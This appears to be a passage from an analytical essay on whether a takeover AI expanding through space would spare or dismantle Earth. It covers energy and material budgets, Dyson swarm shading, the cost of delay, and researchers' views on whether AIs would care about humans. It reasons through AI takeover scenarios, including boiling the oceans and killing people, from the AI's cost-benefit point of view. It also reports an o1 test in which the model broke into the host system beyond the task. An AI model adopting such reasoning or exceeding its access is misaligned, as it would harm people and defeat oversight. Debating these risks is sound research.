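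A slower programme could remove matter from the Sun while other work continued. Harry simulates removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year to keep Earth habitable as the Sun ages, and estimates that this would take about one percent of the Sun's energy output. After 5.1 billion years, it would have removed 13 percent of the Sun, including about 600 Earth masses of heavy elements. Collecting the first Earth mass of heavy elements would take about 8.5 million years.

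Removing gas might also make the Sun last longer, which would matter to an agent that depends on its light. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that a slower programme could add six to ten billion years to the Sun's hydrogen-burning life, but in Harry's simulation the gain is only 0.4 billion years. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Scoggins and Kipping combine models of natural stars of different masses, and acknowledge that a star made lighter partway through its life would have a different core. Harry's simulation follows a single star as it loses mass, so it is probably the better guide.

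Star lifting therefore limits how long Earth's rock would stay valuable to an agent needing material. The rock is worth most when the agent has used up the small bodies but can't yet mine the giant planets or the Sun. Once it can, Earth is still an easy source, but it would add only about 0.02 percent to the supply.

### Turning matter into energy

An agent that could release a large share of matter's rest-mass energy would value Earth as fuel. Fusion can't release that much energy from rock. Iron, which makes up about a third of Earth, can release almost no energy through fusion. Fusing all of the planet's oxygen, magnesium and silicon into iron would release at most about 0.04 percent of Earth's rest-mass energy, and some of the reactions need temperatures of billions of degrees. The hydrogen in the oceans is much better fuel, but fusing all of it would release only as much energy as the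 Sun puts out in about eight years.

Black holes can release far more energy, and they work equally well with any kind of matter. Gas that falls towards a black hole usually forms a spinning disc around it. Friction heats the disc, which radiates energy as its matter spirals inwards. This continues until the matter reaches the smallest stable orbit and drops in. The energy it has radiated by then, as a fraction of its rest-mass energy, is

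1 − √(8/9) ≈ 6 percent

for a black hole that doesn't spin. Around a spinning black hole, matter can orbit closer and lose more energy first. At the greatest possible spin, the fraction is

1 − 1/√3 ≈ 42 percent.

If the agent collected 10 percent of the energy in Earth's mass, it would get about 5 × 10^40 joules. This equals more than four million years of the Sun's output and over 200 million times the energy needed to dismantle the planet. Even if the agent wasted 99 percent of this, it would still have over two million times the energy needed to dismantle the planet.

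#### Finding or making a black hole

The nearest known black hole is about 1,600 light-years away. The agent could send Earth's rock there at one percent of the speed of light, which would take about 160,000 years. Accelerating a kilogram to that speed takes 4.5 × 10^12 joules, and slowing it down could take as much. Together, these would use about a thousandth of the energy the kilogram would later release.

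The agent could also make very small black holes nearby, as Olson supposes advanced civilizations might. In theory, black holes lose mass as radiation, and smaller ones lose it faster. This could in principle release nearly all of the matter's energy, though some would escape as particles that are very hard to catch.

Building and feeding a black hole would be extremely difficult. A black hole of a million tonnes would be several hundred times narrower than a proton. To create it, the agent would have to squeeze at least 9 × 10^25 joules, about a quarter of a second of the Sun's output, into that space. The hole would radiate at least 3.6 × 10^14 watts, and to keep it from shrinking, the agent would have to push several grams of matter into it every second against that radiation. No known law of physics forbids this, but nobody has shown that it could work.

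#### The planet as a share of the fuel

The same technology would make the star's matter valuable too. If 10 percent of its mass is converted to energy, a kilogram of matter yields 9 × 10^15 joules, about 47,000 times the minimum energy needed to lift it from the Sun. The Sun's mass would yield as much energy as the Sun emits in about 1.5 trillion years at its present output. Earth would still provide only about three millionths of the total, and the energy saved by mining a planet instead of a star would hardly matter.

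Earth would make up a larger share of the agent's energy supply if the agent could convert planets to energy but not lift gas from the Sun. Through a black hole, Earth would yield as much energy as the Sun emits in four million years, adding about 0.09 percent to the light the Sun has yet to emit. Jupiter would add over 300 times as much. Harry calculates that fusion alone, using the giant planets' helium and some of their hydrogen, would yield 4.9 × 10^40 joules, almost as much as Earth would yield through a black hole.

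On larger scales, planets remain a small part of the fuel. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the stars in a large cluster of galaxies have about 700 times the mass of its planets and other solid matter, and that the gas between the galaxies outweighs the stars by 17 to one. An agent in a hurry could take the stars apart and feed them to black holes of hundreds of millions of solar masses, and the planets would add a negligible amount of fuel.

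In Olson's model, expanding civilizations turn 1 to 5 percent of the universe's matter into radiation. Olson assumes they can't use dark matter, so this is about 6 to 30 percent of ordinary matter. In the main scenario, they take ten billion years to burn half of the matter they can use. At that pace, an agent would have no need to burn a particular planet early. But Olson treats matter as evenly spread through space, so we can't tell from the model whether planets would be burned first or last.

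### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent that had gathered all this matter might do better to wait before using it. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Space is now at about 3 K, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will approach its minimum of about 3 × 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase roughly 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. At that temperature, they estimate, Earth's rest-mass energy alone would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

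The aestivation hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why we see no aliens. Advanced civilizations might claim their territory early, leave machines to guard it, and lie dormant until the universe cools.

The full factor of 10^30 is probably unattainable. Space will cool to about 10^-8 K in some 270 billion years, and below that temperature quantum effects limit how well matter can store information. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 K a more realistic working temperature. The gain would then be a factor of about 300 million, so Earth's matter would be worth as much to the agent as several hundred Suns are worth today. The Sun's matter would gain by the same factor, so Earth's share of the total would not change.

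Waiting to dismantle a planet could matter a great deal to its inhabitants. A planet keeps its rest-mass energy without upkeep, so a patient agent could leave it whole for a very long time. Harry puts the natural end of Earth's habitability about a billion years from now. The agent might have to move or dismantle Earth when the Sun swells into a red giant several billion years later, but life there would have died out naturally long before then. This assumes that the agent had not already blocked the planet's sunlight.

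Bennett and colleagues reject the reason for waiting, arguing that Sandberg and colleagues assume a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending heat into the cold background of space. The computer could also transfer disorder to any matter that is not already as disordered as it can be. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one could power the erasure of information until both reached the same temperature. The number of bits it could erase would depend on how far the objects were from that final state, and waiting for space to cool would not increase it.

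By this argument, waiting doesn't benefit an agent until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. After that, letting space cool further would help, because the agent could use the temperature difference between its matter and space. The agent would still have a reason to secure resources early, but not this reason to delay using them. Bennett and colleagues add that their own simple model, like the one they criticize, may not hold in a realistic expanding universe.

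By their argument, an agent could also use matter that has no usable energy of its own. Once everything it controlled had reached a single temperature, the agent could build an insulated container and trap some of the colder background radiation inside. It could then run an engine between its own warmer matter and the trapped radiation to power more erasures, without waiting for space to cool. The agent could repeat this for as long as it could find matter to build containers. The containers could be made of inert material, so even the cold rock of a dead planet would be worth taking.

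## What does an expanding AI give up by leaving the planet alone?

An AI that spares Earth gives up the planet's rock and the sunlight that falls on it. It also has to stop its Dyson swarm from shading or overheating the planet, and it may have to expand more slowly. If the AI started on Earth, it would lose far more from even a short delay than from everything else combined.

### Rock and light

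An AI with a complete swarm would have little use for Earth's rock, except for repairs or for building computers and memory. Even for those uses, Earth would add only about 0.02 percent to the AI's supply of heavy elements if that supply included the Sun's.

The AI gives up even less in sunlight, since Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. But the swarm is in the way, so the AI must give up more than that light to get it to Earth.

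### A gap that follows the planet

The swarms that need the least material orbit well inside Earth's orbit, so they would block Earth's sunlight unless the AI left a gap. Drescher (2026) calculates in *Welfare Biology and AI* that, on Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury, Earth would lose only a few percent of its light by year 28 and nearly all the rest in the last two or three years.

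The gap has to follow Earth, but the collectors around it move faster than Earth does. The Sun's gravity is stronger closer in, so an object there must move faster to stay in orbit. The speed of a circular orbit is

v = √(GM/a),

where M is the Sun's mass and *a* is the distance from the Sun. Earth moves at 30 kilometres per second and takes a year to go round. A collector at Mercury's distance moves at 48 and takes 88 days, so it passes between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days. A hole in one group of collectors would soon leave Earth behind, and the gap has to pass continually from one group to the next.

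The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, describes a gap between solar collectors that keeps sunlight on Earth as possible but hard to set up (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*). A collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun could keep pace with Earth only if the pressure of sunlight cancelled 94 percent of the Sun's gravity, so it would have to be a film weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre.

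#### How big the gap must be

Drescher compares two designs for a swarm at Mercury's distance. A gap that follows the line from the Sun to Earth as Earth moves takes up about 5 × 10^-10 of the sphere. A permanently empty ring, wide enough to keep that line clear all year, takes up about 4 × 10^-5.

Both figures are correct if the Sun is a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth. Light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, so the beam is widest at the Sun and narrows towards Earth. At a fraction *f* of the way to Earth, its radius is

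r = (1 − f) × R(Sun) + f × R(Earth).

At Mercury's distance, *f* is 0.387 and the beam is about 860,000 kilometres across. The moving gap therefore takes up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, about 30,000 times Drescher's figure, and the ring takes up 0.7 percent.

A worse problem with the ring is that orbiting collectors can't stay out of it. The plane of every orbit passes through the Sun's centre, so every collector either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice per orbit. Only collectors that use the pressure of sunlight to hover could leave the ring empty.

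Turning each collector edge-on to the Sun while it is inside the beam would be easier. Each crossing takes 4 to 6.5 hours, depending on the direction of the orbit. At any moment, about one collector in 70,000 would be idle. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it.

The AI could also enclose the Sun completely and light Earth with lamps. If a third of the captured sunlight became electricity and half of that became light, the lamps would use about three billionths of the swarm's electricity.

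#### Upkeep

Drescher warns that a swarm designed to spare Earth could still shade it over time, as collectors failed or drifted. In a swarm one layer deep, if one collector in a hundred got stuck facing the Sun, Earth would lose about one percent of its sunlight. That loss would cool the planet by roughly 0.7 degrees, before accounting for any feedback.

But the AI would already have to steer its collectors and remove dead ones to prevent collisions, so keeping the gap open would take little extra effort.

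### Heat from the swarm

A swarm also gives off heat, because nearly all the energy it collects eventually leaves as infrared radiation. If the swarm radiates evenly outwards, each square metre at Earth's distance receives as much power in infrared as it used to receive in sunlight. Without a gap for sunlight, Earth would be dark, but it would freeze only if the AI sent this heat elsewhere.

With a gap, Earth would get both the sunlight and the infrared. It reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all the infrared, so it would take in about 2.4 times as much energy as it does now. It would warm by more than 60 degrees even before the extra water vapour trapped more heat. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the need to aim the infrared carefully among the disadvantages, for the AI, of sparing Earth.

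To keep the warming below 0.7 degrees, the AI would have to direct more than 99 percent of this infrared away from Earth. It could do so with flat radiators that keep their edges pointed at Earth as they orbit. This would constrain the swarm's design, but the AI would give up almost no energy, since the radiators could release the same heat in other directions.

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would need no gap, but it would trap heat around the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that only a swarm of this kind could let life on Earth continue while staying cool enough for solar cells to work well. But a complete one would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, built from about 2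 percent of Earth's mass in silicon. It would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees but generate only 4 percent of the Sun's power. The AI would give up far less with an inner swarm that has a moving gap.

### What delay costs

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so some galaxies are already too far away to reach, even at the speed of light. Cosmologists call the boundary of the reachable region the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the horizon 16.5 billion light-years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it.

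Each year, the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light-year relative to the galaxies. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

By Ord's figures, delaying expansion by a year would lose roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or about three galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of them, and a billion years would lose 20 percent. These proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light, although slower craft can reach fewer galaxies.

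An AI that runs on starlight would also lose the light that stars emitted while it waited. The Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, so a year's delay would lose about 2 × 10^-10 of its remaining light, which roughly doubles the total loss from waiting. However, Ord notes that these limits hold only if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, the AI loses less by waiting.

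#### Comparing a planet with a delay

Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, averaging half the Sun's mass. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, near the lower end of that range. If there are 10^21 stars, Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^-27 of their total mass. Dividing this fraction by the yearly loss gives 3 × 10^-17 years, or about a billionth of a second.

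If the AI delayed its whole expansion by one second, it would lose about a billion times as much matter as Earth contains. The table converts the other losses in the same way, assuming 10^21 stars, each as bright as the Sun.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Solar System's supply | Equivalent delay to the whole expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's rock | 3 × 10^-6 of the mass | a billionth of a second |
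| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the light | less than a trillionth of a second |
| All the light through a moving gap | 1.4 × 10^-5 of the light | two billionths of a second |
| All the light through an empty ring | 0.7 percent of the light | a millionth of a second |

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the delays for light should be somewhat longer. If there are 10^23 stars, all four delays are a hundred times shorter. If the AI's probes could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth as much matter, and all four delays would be a thousand times longer. Even then, giving up Earth's rock would delay the AI by no more than a millionth of a second.

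### How long sparing Earth would take

How much the AI would lose by sparing Earth therefore depends mostly on how much this would slow it down. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. These estimates include scenarios where the AI wrecks Earth's surface while people live in shelters. In a later comment, the essay's author estimates that sparing Earth itself, by moving more of the growth into space, would cause a delay of less than three years and probably less than one. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that the delay from keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would be "more like a month than a year".

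*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that either choice would lose the AI less than a billionth of its long-run resources. This agrees with Ord's cosmology, in which a three-year delay would lose about 5 × 10^-10 of the reachable galaxies and a one-month delay about 1.5 × 10^-11. The three-year delay would still lose nine or ten galaxies.

The estimates of the delay itself are guesses, but a simple model of growth can test them. Suppose that an AI free to use Earth as it liked would begin its expansion into space with *k* times as much industry as one that spared the planet. If industry in space doubles every T months, the AI that spared Earth would catch up after

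T × log₂ k

months. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors double about every eight months. If sparing Earth meant starting with a thousandth as much industry, the delay would be 80 months, or nearly seven years. That would lose about 1.2 × 10^-9 of the reachable galaxies, slightly more than a billionth. If industry doubled every month, the delay would be ten months. So the essay's estimates are reasonable if industry in space grows quickly or if Earth would give only a modest head start, but they could be several times too low if neither is true.

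#### The argument from time

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the opposing view, that an AI starting on Earth would lose time by leaving the planet alone. It could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes for other stars. On this view, if the AI left these resources unused, galaxies would move out of reach during the delay.

The oceans could be very useful at first as a heat sink. Heating them and boiling them away would absorb about 3.7 × 10^27 joules. Spread over one year, that is about 1.2 × 10^20 watts, or 700 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. An AI with fusion reactors but few radiators could therefore run far more machinery than the planet could otherwise keep cool.

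An AI might destroy the oceans even if it didn't plan to use them as coolant. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that if energy use on an Earth-like planet keeps growing exponentially, the waste heat eventually removes its liquid water.

The AI would soon have little use for the oceans as coolant, because it could build radiators in space instead. Radiators at 1,000 K with about four times Earth's surface area could release the same heat indefinitely. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh about as much as a stony asteroid 11 kilometres across.

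The argument that the AI would need Earth's matter for probes is much weaker. The heaviest of Armstrong and Sandberg's fleets has about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes of 15 tonnes each, two for every galaxy within reach. Together they would weigh 23 billion tonnes, about as much as an asteroid 2.5 kilometres across. Even if each probe carried a 500-tonne replicator instead of a 30-gram one, the fleet would weigh less than half as much as Ceres.

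The launches need far more energy than Earth can quickly provide. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching the fusion-powered fleet would take the Sun's whole output for six hours, if collectors turned a third of the light into power and launchers turned half of that into motion. If the AI launched the same fleet from Earth using fusion power at the same efficiencies, the deuterium in the oceans would be enough fuel, but the waste heat would be nearly 2,000 times what the oceans could absorb. With its surface at 1,000 K, Earth would need more than 7,000 years to radiate that heat away. To launch the whole fleet sooner, the AI would have to build most of its power supply in space.

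Earth could still help the AI reach that point sooner. By the same conversion, starting the whole expansion one day earlier would be worth as much as the matter in about 90 trillion Earths. The supplement is therefore right that time matters far more than the material used. But most of the time saved would come from using Earth's surface and oceans, which are a very small part of its mass. An AI in a hurry would have a strong reason to cover the land with factories and boil the seas, but almost no reason to take the rest of the planet apart.

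#### When delay costs less or more

Slowing down can also benefit the AI. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster, or improves the chance of a successful launch by as much. A superintelligence might therefore spend months testing its probes. If it had enough industry for the launches by the time testing ended, sparing Earth until then would not delay them.

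An impatient AI would lose much more from delay. If it valued everything one percent less for each year it had to wait, putting off all its plans for a year would reduce their value by one percent, which is more than 50 million times the fraction of galaxies lost. But it would hardly care about other galaxies, since the nearest large one is 2.5 million light-years away. Earth and the Solar System would be a far larger share of everything it valued, so the comparison with 10^21 stars would no longer apply.

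Competition could also increase how much an AI loses by delaying its expansion. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes several AIs in an industrial race that fail to coordinate. Any one of them that slowed down to protect people might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. It could lose far more from a month's delay than the galaxies that move out of reach in that month.

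### Planets that a probe reaches later

An inhabited planet at another star would save the AI much less time, because a probe that starts on an asteroid doesn't need the planet to begin building. Its first machines would already be where radiators work well, so they wouldn't need oceans for cooling, and a small asteroid could supply the material for any further probes.

A delay at that star would also affect much less of the expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of probes to reach nearly every star, with each generation leaving for almost all its targets at once. Most systems would therefore send out no further probes. If sparing a planet slowed one of these systems by a year, the AI would lose a year of that system's output, but the rest of the expansion would continue on schedule.

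The exceptions are the systems that launch probes to other stars or galaxies, because dismantling the inhabited planet too early could itself cause the delay. Taking Earth apart uses at least 6.8 days of the Sun's energy output. If the AI did this before launching its probes, and only the energy supply limited the work, it would lose about 600 trillion times as much matter as it gained.

In practice, waste heat would stop the AI from using energy on Earth that fast, so it could dismantle Earth and launch probes at the same time. But if it diverted a ten-thousandth of its power from a six-hour launch, the launch would take about two seconds longer. If that delayed the whole fleet, the AI would lose about two billion Earths' worth of matter, and in those six hours it would have removed almost nothing from Earth.

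An AI that wants as much matter as possible should therefore finish its launches before it starts dismantling an inhabited planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, launching 30-gram replicators to other galaxies would take hours, and launching them to stars in the home galaxy would take about as long again. With 500-tonne replicators, the intergalactic launches alone could take up to 11,400 years. After the last launch, dismantling the planet could no longer delay the expansion, so the AI could do it as slowly as the heat required.

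## Does a very small gain decide what the AI does?

An AI with no reason to keep an inhabited planet will dismantle it for any gain, however small compared with its wealth. But because the gain is so small, even a very weak reason to keep the planet could outweigh it. Much of the disagreement about Earth's prospects is over whether an AI would have such a reason.

### The billionaire and the $77

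In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (MIRI, 2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the claim that the Solar System is too large for a superintelligence to bother with Earth. He compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, then owned. Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks, though he would hardly notice the loss.

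Yudkowsky describes this argument as narrow, since it proves only that being rich gives someone no reason to spend money on a goal they don't share. He writes that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but that whether Arnault wants the cookie matters far more than how rich he is. The argument doesn't settle whether an AI would want to spare Earth. Yudkowsky thinks an AI wouldn't, but for other reasons.

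He also points out that an AI that did care about people could keep them alive without a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Some readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* thought Arnault was a poor example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity. That is roughly 0.06 percent of his wealth, more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. But Arnault chose those causes, so his gifts don't contradict Yudkowsky's point.

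Another reader argued that Arnault turns strangers down partly because he couldn't afford to say yes to all of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, whereas humanity would be asking the AI for only one Earth. A third replied that humans have no special claim, since other species and the AI's own earlier versions could ask for just as much. An AI could spare every inhabited planet and lose very little, though it would still need a reason to do so. Even if every star had one Earth, sparing them all would mean giving up matter equal to about six millionths of the stars' mass.

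### A rule for sparing a planet

Let G be the gain from dismantling the planet, after subtracting the energy, delay and equipment it takes but before counting anything the intact planet is worth. Let V be the value of the intact planet to the agent. The agent should spare the planet if

V > G.

For an indifferent agent, V is zero, so any G above zero makes dismantling worthwhile. G depends on how the agent values additional resources.

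Suppose the value an AI gets from its resources rises in proportion to how much it has. Earth's matter is worth as much to it when it owns 10^21 stars as when it owns one. If sparing Earth caused no delay, the AI would do so only if it preferred a living Earth to whatever else it could make from the planet's six trillion trillion kilograms of material.

#### Diminishing returns

An agent could instead care less about each extra kilogram as it gets richer. Suppose its value is the logarithm of its resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If it owns R and adds r, its value rises by

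ln(1 + r/R) ≈ r/R.

For an agent that owns 10^21 stars, adding Earth is worth about 6 × 10^-27 on this scale, while doubling its resources is worth 0.69, or about 10^26 times more. But the gain from Earth is still positive, because more resources are always slightly better, even if the value the agent gets from them approaches a ceiling it can never reach.

Diminishing returns also apply to the resources the agent uses to dismantle a planet. These are the same resources it gains, so as the agent gets richer, the planet's material and the energy used to dismantle it lose value in the same proportion. If the planet yields more than the dismantling uses up, the agent still gains.

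Diminishing returns can make the planet much easier to save. If V stays the same while the agent gets richer, G will eventually fall below it. Suppose the logarithmic agent valued a living Earth at only a trillionth as much as a doubling of its resources. With 10^21 stars, it would still value the living Earth about 10^14 times as much as Earth's matter.

#### A fixed target

Some agents might want only a certain amount of resources, such as enough computers to finish one enormous calculation. Once such an agent has enough, more matter adds nothing, and G falls to zero or below because dismantling takes effort. The agent would leave the planet alone if it could reach its target without the planet's matter.

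The Go-playing program AlphaGo behaved a little like this. One reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* recalled that Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed the games AlphaGo played against itself, often found it carelessly giving up points late in games it was already winning. Because its goal was to win by any margin, it might turn a lead of 2.5 points into a win by half a point.

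An agent in the physical world could rarely be as sure of success as AlphaGo was at the end of a won game. It might use extra matter for spare computers, better defences or another way to check its results, so that matter would have some value to it.

Yudkowsky also doubts that such agents would stay modest. An agent that wants only "enough" could reach its target by building a second agent that wants as much as possible. He also argues that if an AI has a hundred separate preferences, at least one is probably open-ended, and that one would be reason enough to collect all the Sun's light. The first argument shows only that a modest agent could build a greedy one. The modest agent might well decide not to, since a greedy agent could interfere with its target.

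Yudkowsky's other argument is about which AIs companies choose to build. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and make another. He expects training on harder problems to make AIs more persistent, and cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test meant the program wasn't running. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the program and had it print the answer. Persistence in reaching a target is different from wanting more after reaching it, so the test is weak evidence that AIs would have open-ended goals.

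AIs that reach planets around other stars would mostly have open-ended goals, because an AI with a modest target would seldom need to leave its home system.

#### A billionth for other aims

Suppose an agent sets aside a billionth of its resources for aims other than growth, including leaving existing creatures alone. If it owned only the Solar System's matter, that share would be about one three-thousandth of Earth's mass, too little to spare Earth. If it expected to own 10^21 stars, the share would be a trillion stars, and Earth's matter would be a negligible part of it.

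For an AI that started on Earth, the delay from sparing Earth would use up much more of the allowance than giving up the planet's matter would. By Ord's figures for how fast galaxies move out of reach, an allowance of a billionth would cover a delay of about five and a half years, which is longer than most estimates of that delay. A trillionth would cover only two days, less than almost every estimate. At a star that sends out no further probes, even a trillionth would be far more than enough to spare a planet.

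### Would an AI care even slightly?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks many AIs might. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would gain an AI at most a billionth of its resources. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than that.

Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many different goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would get its preferences from a messy process and would have dealt with the civilization that built it, so there are many ways it could come to care slightly about that civilization. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50 percent that an AI would care this much, but not one as low as 10 percent.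 He still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, partly because AIs might fight one another.

Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, agrees that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then build an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who decide to preserve the environment and end up changing it, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that liked living planets might likewise rebuild one to its own taste, which could kill the original inhabitants. This is a serious problem if the AI cares about a type of thing, such as forests or minds, but less so if it cares about the particular creatures that already exist.

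Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, originally thought there was about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that they would have this motive and it would be strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing people. In a later comment, he gave only a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. These numbers are guesses about the survival of people, whom an AI could keep alive in a shelter while it dismantled the planet.

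#### A galaxy for a planet

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of the budget on it. Suppose the delay from preserving Earth would put one galaxy out of the AI's reach. Even if that is only a billionth of what the AI could otherwise reach, the galaxy has perhaps a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of their fruit money on apples.

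Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that share could accomplish. He agreed that an AI might prefer to preserve Earth and still choose the galaxy, but he wouldn't call that enough caring. Another reader thought it was absurd to expect this kind of caring from a superintelligence, because the AI would have to ignore the size of what it was giving up. The reader saw this as a human habit that would damage the AI's abilities elsewhere.

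The objection is strongest for an AI that starts on Earth and values resources in proportion to their amount. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars, averaging half the Sun's mass, has more than 10^16 times Earth's mass. The AI would give up that galaxy for a living Earth only if it valued the planet more than 10^16 times as much as an equal mass of anything else.

The objection is much weaker for a planet that a probe reaches later, because by sparing it the AI would usually give up little more than the rock. The AI would spare the planet if it valued the planet slightly more than the computers or spare parts it could build from that rock.

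#### Alien animals and microbes

Greenblatt concedes that some AIs might care only about the final arrangement of matter. Such an AI would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. It would kill aliens as readily as humans to make something it liked better, even if sparing them meant giving up almost nothing. He thinks most people aren't like that. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total benefit, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

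One reader doubted that human respect for others extends very far. He imagined a planet of conscious beings who believed they were morally obliged to build a machine that would turn them and their children into paperclips. He predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention.

An AI might learn to care about humans because they appear throughout its training data, but that care would not protect life on another planet. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, including humans and possibly animals. This respect would apply equally to a civilization of octopuses, because it would depend only on their already being there.

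Microbes are a harder case. As far as anyone knows, they don't want anything, so respect for the wishes of others would give an AI no reason to spare them. It would have to value life itself, or rare natural things. Space agencies clean spacecraft bound for Mars, but mainly so that microbes from Earth don't spoil the search for life there.

Humans set aside land for other species. One reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compared Earth's share of the planets' mass, about 0.2 percent, with the share of Earth's land in national parks. Others replied that parks are mostly on land of low economic value and that people keep them for their own enjoyment, although some parks near cities take up valuable space. Parks are good evidence that people who value nature will give up far more for it than an AI would need to, but they are little evidence of whether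 an AI would value it.

Planets with only microbes may be much more common than planets with animals. On Earth, animals have existed for only about the last sixth of the history of life. If life elsewhere develops at a similar pace, a probe that arrived at a random time would usually find only microbes, and the AI's concern for people or animals wouldn't save them.

An AI with no concern for life could still value an intact planet as something to study, as a means of trade, or as insurance in case the AI is in a simulation whose makers reward restraint. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) describes trade as creating new value.

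### Practical reasons to leave a planet alone

An AI might also leave a planet alone because it had something better to do. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI would have limited machines and attention at any time, so stripping the life from Antarctica might take too much work when the same machines could be turning Mercury into a Dyson sphere. Another reader replied that an AI short of machines would build more.

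The shortage of machines would probably last a few decades at most. An industry that doubled every eight months, like Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, would grow a millionfold in about 13 years. Waste heat limits how many machines can usefully work on Mercury, so the AI could soon have spare ones to send to Venus or an inhabited planet.

An AI might also neglect a planet because the gain from dismantling it is so small. Greenblatt observes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that people and organizations are bad at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources and differ from their other work. He makes this point about an AI that slightly wants to save people but never does so. Mining one more planet, however, would be very similar to the rest of the AI's work. A planet that is a negligible share of the AI's whole territory may also be nearly half the solid matter around its star.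 Machines with general orders to use all the solid bodies they find would dismantle it unless someone told them to make an exception.

In a comment on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a reader pointed out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but gains more by leaving it alone. A superintelligence might likewise find that killing people and taking their atoms was easy but not worth the trouble, especially if it made other AIs distrust it. Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone while losing almost nothing.

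On a planet with only microbes, nothing would resist the AI, so dismantling the planet would mostly take energy, equipment and time, and the material gained could often be worth it. The comparison with Costa Rica therefore works best for an AI that already has a complete swarm, has plenty of spare parts and can't turn rock into energy. That AI might never have a good reason to take the planet apart.

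An AI might also not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt suggests that it might dislike change. But if several AIs held power and even one wanted to expand quickly, he expects that it would do so unless the others stopped it or reached an agreement with it.

Most of these reasons would only delay the AI's dismantling of the planet. Busy machines eventually finish their work, and a slow expansion can still reach every planet. The delay could be very valuable to the inhabitants, since a few centuries would let everyone now alive live out a natural life. About a billion years would cover the rest of the time that Earth would naturally stay habitable.

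### When AIs compete

An AI loses far more by delaying when it has a rival. Christiano points out in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that moving a couple of days sooner would gain the AIs little as a group in the long run, but could give one of them a much larger share. He thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

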